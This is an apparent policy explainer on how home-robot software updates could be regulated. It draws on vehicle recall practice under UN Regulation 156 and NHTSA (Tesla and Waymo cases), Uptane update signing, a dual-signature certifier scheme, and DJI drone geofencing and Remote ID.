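American production does not show that a robot is safe, either. If Figure's humanoids passed the 65% test, the Covered List would not stop their sale, even if a court confirmed the impact forces alleged by the company's former head of product safety. A direct test would determine who can send updates, whether the robot checks their signatures, and whether a hostile update could remove its speed and force limits. The FCC is developing a cybersecurity label for smart-home products, the Cyber Trust Mark, which could cover some of these points, but the label is voluntary.

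The ban is therefore an imprecise way to protect households from intruders. It makes more sense as a way to build an American industry, and the conditions for approval suggest the government gives that aim considerable weight.

### Recalling a robot that injures people

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency responsible for most household products, handles cases in which a robot already in a home hits someone. The FCC's ban does not cover them. The CPSC does not approve products before sale, but it sets binding safety limits for a few. For example, the blade of a walk-behind lawn mower must stop within three seconds after the user releases the handle. A robot mower has no such handle, and there is no comparable federal rule for home humanoids.

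Makers, importers and shops must tell the CPSC within 24 hours of obtaining information suggesting that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The agency and the company then usually negotiate a voluntary recall, in which the company offers a repair, replacement or refund. If the company refuses, the CPSC can order a recall after a hearing. It can also warn the public itself or ask a court to act against an imminent danger.

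The law treats an importer as a manufacturer, so the CPSC does not have to pursue a maker in China. But if that maker refused to supply a corrected update, the importer could do little more than offer refunds and ask owners to stop using their robots, much as in the German example.

A company can carry out a recall with a software update. In 2014 the smart-home company Nest recalled about 440,000 smoke alarms because people could accidentally silence them by waving a hand. Nest sent an automatic update that disabled the gesture control, and owners whose alarms were offline had to connect them to receive it. It is unclear whether anyone has recalled a home robot this way in the United States.

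This method would suit a humanoid whose new walking program made it brake too slowly. The maker could restore the old braking distance overnight and count how many robots had installed the repair. Repairs are harder to count when the recalled product is a toaster. The CPSC should also require a new stopping test. For robots that are offline, the maker would need to send the owner a letter or arrange a service visit.

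The agency may also have too few commissioners. President Trump removed three in May 2025 and another left that August, leaving only one of the five seats filled. Staff can still negotiate recalls, but a company that fought a compulsory order could question whether one commissioner had the authority to issue it. It is unclear whether the Commission has since regained its normal quorum of three.

The recall rules can also conflict with the FCC's ban. A software update that shortens the braking distance should qualify for the waiver. But if the repair requires a new sensor board or safety processor, the maker of a foreign robot might need permission from the Department of War before installing it. The FCC could prevent this by extending the waiver to hardware changes that the CPSC has accepted as part of a recall.

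## Cars and drones: older rules for limits set in software

American car regulators have handled recalls by software update for years. Regulators in Europe and Japan go further and audit a carmaker's update process before they approve its cars. Drone rules instead address how to keep a machine out of forbidden places after a stranger has bought it. For both cars and drones, someone other than the owner normally controls the software.

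### A car update under UN Regulation 156

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, a carmaker needs official approval for each type of car before selling it. An approval authority checks the brakes, steering and other systems against a series of UN regulations. This worked well while cars stayed as they left the factory. Regulation 156 deals with cars that change afterwards, and it entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021). It covers cars, buses, lorries, trailers and tractors that can receive software updates. The process has six steps:

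1. The maker writes down how it develops, tests, protects, delivers and records updates. The approval authority, or a testing organisation working for it, audits these procedures and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years.
2. Before each update, the maker identifies the target vehicles, confirms that the new software suits their hardware, and works out which other systems depend on the part it is changing.
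3. The maker assesses whether the update alters anything on which an approval relies, or adds a function that the approved car did not have.
4. If so, the maker returns to the authority, which can extend the approval, ask for more tests or require a new approval.
5. The car checks that the update is authentic and complete and that the battery has enough power to finish. The driver receives an explanation of what will change. If driving during the installation would be unsafe, the car must prevent it.
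6. If the installation fails, the car restores the old version or enters a safe state. The maker keeps a record of the update's purpose, the systems it affects and the test results.

The software company itemis notes that the same rules apply to updates by cable in a workshop.

Step 6 needs care on a robot that refuses old software. If the version counter moves up before the new version has started successfully, the robot can't go back to the old one.

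### The identification number and the need for new approval

The regulation also introduces the RXSWIN, an identification number for approved software. The X stands for the number of another UN regulation. UL Solutions, a testing company, gives the example of steering, which comes under Regulation 79. The RXSWIN then starts with RX79, followed by the maker's own number for that version of the steering software. An inspector can read the RXSWIN through a standard connector in the car. If the car does not store it, the maker must declare the software versions to the authority.

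Makers must change the RXSWIN when a software change leads to an extended or new approval. They can leave it unchanged for smaller changes, so two cars with the same RXSWIN may contain slightly different software. It is therefore less exact than the measurements in remote attestation, although the maker keeps a register of the software versions behind each number. The regulation requires makers to protect the number against unauthorised changes, but the car reports it without the proof that a protected chip could give.

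| Update | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Repair to the music player | No new approval |
| Steering repair that leaves every approved characteristic unchanged | The maker records its assessment and the old approval stands |
| Stronger steering by the lane-keeping system | Extended or new approval |
| Hands-free driving on a car approved without it | New approval for that function |

The carmaker makes the initial decision about which row an update belongs in. The authority may see that decision only in a later audit, so a carmaker that misjudges an update, or wants to avoid a delay, can release it without new approval. Still, the rule is stricter than European robot law, because a carmaker has to assess every update, while a robot maker can argue that a change it planned needs no new assessment.

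Type approval does not fully settle how a registered car may be updated. In slides for the carmaker Stellantis, Zastrow (2021) noted that updates affecting an approval also depend on national registration law, and called on countries to harmonise it. A document summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* interprets the amended regulation as requiring an identification number for each approval that the maker assesses when it updates registered vehicles, unless it plans no updates for that system. In April 2026 a UN working group discussed which regulations should use these numbers (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). One was Regulation 89, which covers speed limiters, the part of a car most like the limits a home robot needs. The group put it in square brackets, which usually mark text that members have not yet agreed.

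Regulation 155 requires makers to manage cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life and has its own audit and certificate. It covers cars, goods vehicles and trailers with at least one electronic control unit, among other vehicles, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* by Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency. itemis writes that authorities usually audit it together with the regulation on software updates, because attackers can use an update to get into a car.

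### How American regulators treat a remote fix

In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars instead of having each type approved in advance, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks afterwards. NHTSA opened an audit of the Tesla Cybercab's certification on 3 September 2026, the same day Tesla put the first Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

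Federal law treats a safety defect in a car's software like a mechanical one. A maker that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days, notify owners, repair the cars free of charge and count the repairs. An over-the-air update can be the repair, but the maker still has to file the recall. In a November 2025 email about driverless Waymo taxis that had passed stopped school buses, NHTSA asked the company whether it had a software fix and whether it would file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

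A carmaker can sometimes issue a safety update without a recall. Tesla sent out six updates for a feature that lets a parked car drive to its owner, after 159 incidents with minor property damage and no injuries. NHTSA accepted the updates and closed its investigation without a recall, according to Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents*.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

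In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because the controls on Autopilot, which steers and sets the speed under the driver's supervision, might not prevent misuse. NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse seemed to play a part, according to its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024).

Tesla's update made the warnings larger on two models and monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on. It also required drivers to pay more attention near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway, and suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. It added a simpler way to switch the system on, meant to reduce confusion about whether the car was steering.

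Most cars received the update quickly. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) gives these figures:

| Report | Cars remedied, out of 2,031,220 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 1,821,966 | 89.7% |
| January 2025 | 1,993,517 | 98.1% |
| January 2026 | 2,007,492 | 98.8% |

Two years after the recall, 23,728 cars still lacked the remedy. Few workshop recalls fix such a high share of cars, but the count measures only whether cars received the update.

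In April 2024 NHTSA therefore opened a "recall query", an investigation of whether a remedy works. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) reports that the agency had by then found 20 crashes in cars with the update, including nine in which the car hit something in its path. In its own tests with the cabin camera covered, the agency could not find a difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

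NHTSA then looked at whether the remedy would last. Tesla had already changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring. Owners of cars already on the road had to turn on the simpler activation method themselves, and they could turn it off, even while driving. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had released related fixes, such as one against skidding on wet roads, outside the recall.

The 20 crashes alone do not show that the update failed, because some crashes would happen even with a good remedy. To compare crash rates, NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update. It is unclear whether the agency has reached a conclusion. NHTSA's own warning test is stronger evidence of a problem than the crash count. A regulator could test a home robot in a similar way, by measuring its braking distance before and after an update, on a robot that the maker did not choose.

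### Waymo's freeway recalls in 2026

Waymo owns its cars, so its updates do not depend on customers. In April 2026 six of its driverless cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco, partly because the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the events and the remedy.

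Waymo's safety board decided on 8 June to issue a recall. The company reported it on 12 June, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement letter (2026). The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. The first car received the update on 16 June, freeway driving resumed on 25 June, and all 3,871 cars had the update by 29 June.

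The update did not solve the problem. Waymo cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California's motor vehicle department called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard" and banned it. Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed a second recall, for 4,488 cars. That recall includes a newer generation of its system, so some of the later incidents may have involved cars outside the June recall. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the company was still working on a permanent remedy.

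NHTSA's clearest check of a Waymo fix concerns the school buses. Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025 and filed the recall on 10 December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) notes that every affected car already had the new software. The agency later found that most of the reported incidents happened after the fix. According to NHTSA, it opened a recall query on 6 November 2026 to find out why. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). None of the ten investigations that NHTSA opened between 23 October and 19 November concerns the June freeway fix.

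Two features of these recalls would be useful for robots. The regulator can compare incidents before and after a fix without understanding the neural network, and a maker that has no repair can remove the dangerous function. If a humanoid keeps falling while carrying hot pans, the maker could disable that task until it has tested a better controller.

Remote fixes can also succeed. Quartz (2026) reports that in June 2026 NHTSA closed its investigation of power steering failures in 376,241 Teslas after a recall by remote update.

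### Uptane and separate signing keys

All these updates need protection against forgery. If a single key signs every update, a thief who copies it can send any software to every car. Uptane, an update system for vehicles, reduces this risk by dividing the signing among several keys. Researchers at New York University, the University of Michigan and the Southwest Research Institute developed it with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security.

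Uptane builds on The Update Framework, a general design for software updates with four signing roles.

| Role | What its key signs | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for all the roles | Continued use of a stolen key after the maker replaces it |
| Targets | The hash and size of each approved file | Altered or invented files |
| Snapshot | The current version of each list of files | A mixture of files from different releases |
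| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is newest | An attacker hiding a new update from the device |

The maker must sign with the timestamp key often, so it keeps that key on a connected server. The root key is rarely needed and can stay offline in a safe. Any role can also require signatures from several keys, such as three out of five.

A car may have dozens of computers from different suppliers, and each needs the right file. Uptane uses two collections of signed information. The image repository lists every valid file, and its most important keys stay offline. The director repository is online and selects files for each individual car. The car's main computer compares the two repositories' information and accepts a file only if both give the same hash and size. An attacker who takes over the director repository can therefore choose among valid files but cannot add a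 new one.

Small computers in the car may lack the computing power for the whole comparison, so Uptane lets them check only the director's signature and rely on the main computer for the rest. On a robot, the safety controller should do the whole comparison itself, because the design has to assume an intruder can take over the main computer.

The carmaker usually controls both repositories, so Uptane does not stop it from signing an unsafe update.

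### An example with two signatures

A second signature from outside the company would address that gap. The example below is only illustrative, and it is unclear whether any car or home robot on sale requires an independent certifier's signature.

Suppose a robot's safety controller stores two public keys, *K*<sub>M</sub> for the maker and *K*<sub>C</sub> for a certifier. The maker writes a new version *u* of the safety software and signs its hash. The certifier tests that exact file and signs the same hash:

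s<sub>M</sub> = Sign(*k*<sub>M</sub>, H(u))
s<sub>C</sub> = Sign(*k*<sub>C</sub>, H(u))

The controller installs the file only if both signatures pass:

Verify(*K*<sub>M</sub>, H(u), s<sub>M</sub>) ∧ Verify(*K*<sub>C</sub>, H(u), s<sub>C</sub>)

| What reaches the robot | Valid signatures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New AI model | Maker | Installs, because the rule covers only safety software |
| New safety software that passed the certifier's tests | Maker and certifier | Installs |
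| Safety software that doubles the arm's top speed | Maker | Refusal |
| Malicious safety software from a thief with the maker's key | Maker | Refusal |
| Certified file that someone altered afterwards | None, because the hash has changed | Refusal |
| New list of trusted keys that omits the certifier | Maker | Refusal |

The last row matters because a maker that could change the list alone could remove the certifier and then install anything. A rule of "any two keys out of three" would also fail if the maker held two of them, so the robot has to check for one signature from each party.

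Someone must also decide which files count as safety software. The walking program in the earlier braking example would need both signatures too, so a maker that improves it every month would need a monthly review. On a slow wheeled robot with simple brakes, far fewer files would need the certifier's signature.

### The cost in an urgent repair

Suppose 10,000 robots each work four hours a day, or 40,000 hours in total, and a flaw injures someone once per million hours. If the certifier needs five days to review the repair, the expected cost of waiting is

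5 × 40,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.2 injuries

Skipping the review has a cost as well. Suppose one unreviewed repair in 50 contains a new fault that causes ten injuries per million hours, and the maker takes 30 days to correct it. The expected cost is

0.02 × 10 × (30 × 40,000 ÷ 1,000,000) = 0.24 injuries

With these invented figures, the review does only slightly more good than harm. If intruders were exploiting the flaw and had raised the rate to five injuries per million hours, waiting for the review would lead to one injury, and the maker should send the repair at once.

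One solution is to let the maker tighten a limit alone but require both signatures to loosen it. For a speed cap, the controller would accept a file with only the maker's signature if

v<sub>new</sub> ≤ v<sub>old</sub>

The maker could then slow every robot within hours and send the full repair after the review. This works best for wheeled robots, because slowing a humanoid's legs could make it fall. The maker could also disable a robot by setting its speed to zero, just as a remote command apparently disabled Harishankar's vacuum. Any such change should therefore expire unless the certifier signs it within about a week.

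The certifier might also close or lose its key. A reserve key for a successor would have to exist from the start, or robots of that type could never receive new safety software again.

### DJI's flight restrictions

DJI's drones had flight limits that only the maker controlled. From 2013 the company built maps of sensitive places, such as airports, into its software, and the drone compared its satellite position with the map. In some zones the pilot only saw a warning, and in others a pilot with a verified account could unlock the flight. In the most restricted zones the motors would not start unless DJI had granted an exception. A drone that approached such a zone from outside stopped at the edge.

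The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, did not require these blocks. They probably stopped many careless flights, especially by beginners who didn't know the rules. They were less effective against determined pilots, some of whom used modified software to remove them.

In January 2025 DJI replaced the blocks in the United States with warnings. The app now showed official FAA data, and a pilot could dismiss the warning and take off. DJI had made similar changes in several European countries a year earlier.

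DJI described the change as "placing control back in the hands of the drone operators". It argued that it had introduced the blocks when regulators had few rules for small drones, and that the law now made the pilot responsible. It also said that the authorities had a newer tool, Remote ID. DJI's old zones had not always matched the official ones, and firefighters and other pilots with permission to fly sometimes had to wait for the company to unlock their drones.

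Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, criticised the decision. He argued that substantial evidence showed automatic blocks had helped aviation safety, and he expected the change to matter most for pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. The timing also drew attention because a small drone had hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles a few days earlier.

DJI had good reason to correct inaccurate zones and let authorised pilots fly, but less reason to remove the block around a busy airport for someone who bought a drone the day before. A quicker way to unlock flights would have solved most of the problems with inaccurate zones and blocked pilots while keeping the airport block in place for new owners.

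For home robots, how DJI made the change matters more than whether it was right. DJI removed a safety limit from machines that people already owned, and no outside body had to agree. If the FAA had required the blocks and held a second signing key, DJI would have needed the agency's consent. European drone rules do not fill this gap, because they require many drones to warn the pilot about restricted airspace but not to stop.

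### Remote ID

Remote ID leaves the drone free to fly and makes it identifiable. Under the American rule, a drone that has to be registered must broadcast several facts about once a second while it flies:

- a serial number or a temporary session number
- its position, altitude and speed
- the position of the control station, or of the take-off point if the owner has added a separate broadcast module
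- the time, and on drones with built-in Remote ID, whether there is an emergency

The broadcast uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so anyone nearby with a suitable phone app can receive it. Only the authorities can look up the owner's name in the register. A police officer who sees a drone over a stadium can find the pilot, and the FAA can fine the pilot or take away a licence. Pilots had to comply from September 2023, though the FAA delayed enforcement until March 2024. They can fly without a broadcast only in approved areas, such as some model aircraft fields.

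The rule also sets one limit that the drone itself enforces. A drone with built-in Remote ID must test the equipment before each flight and must not take off if the test fails. Enforcement otherwise depends on people, and the US Government Accountability Office reported in 2024 that police forces had limited ability to use the system. A dishonest pilot can disable the broadcast, or send a false one because the basic messages carry no digital signature. Remote ID also works only after the drone is in the air, when it may be too late to prevent a collision.

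### What home robots could borrow

| Rule | Use for a home robot | What the robot lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Audited update process | An outside body inspects how the maker tests updates | Nothing essential |
| Software identification number | An app or repairer identifies the approved safety software | A regular inspection at which someone reads it |
| Recall by software | The maker reports the defect and counts the repairs | A register of owners |
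| Two signatures | The certifier must agree before a limit changes | A certifier with a suitable test |
| Location blocks | The robot stays away from stairs or a child's room | An official map and satellite positioning indoors |
| Remote ID | People outside identify a mower or delivery robot | A good reason to broadcast from inside a home |

The first four rules do not depend on roads or airspace. Regulators could adopt the audit almost unchanged, because it examines the company rather than the machine. The identification number should cover the whole combination of programs the certifier tested.

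Recalls would work less well for robots than for cars. Carmakers can use registration records to find the current owner of a second-hand car, but a robot's maker may not know who bought a robot that has never connected to its servers. Voluntary registration at the time of sale would help, though it would also give the company a list of households with mobile cameras. Countries with regular vehicle inspections can also keep an unrepaired car off the road. Home robots have no similar inspections, and for most of them the cost would be hard to justify.

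On public roads, other people can also see what a car does. The Austin school district documented 19 cases in which Waymo cars passed its buses, and the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, is examining some of those that happened after the fix. In a home, the only evidence may come from the family and the maker's own logs. To compare injuries before and after an update, a regulator would need makers to report incidents and families to have a simple way to report them directly.

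California could stop Waymo's freeway service because the company needed the state's permission to operate there. A household needs no permission to use a robot in the kitchen, and few people would want a government to require it. Authorities could instead attach conditions to the maker's right to sell or update the robot.

Location limits can carry over from drones to consumer robots if the owner draws the map and the robot can apply it without a server, unlike Neato's vacuums. Changing a limit that keeps the robot out of a child's room should require the owner's confirmation, just as changing a speed cap could require the certifier's signature.

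A Remote ID signal makes some sense for a robot mower near a public path, where an injured passer-by may need to find out who is responsible. Inside a home, neighbours and burglars could use the signal to learn that the household owns a robot and when it is running. Visitors can fairly expect to know when a remote operator is watching them, but a light on the robot could show that without a broadcast.
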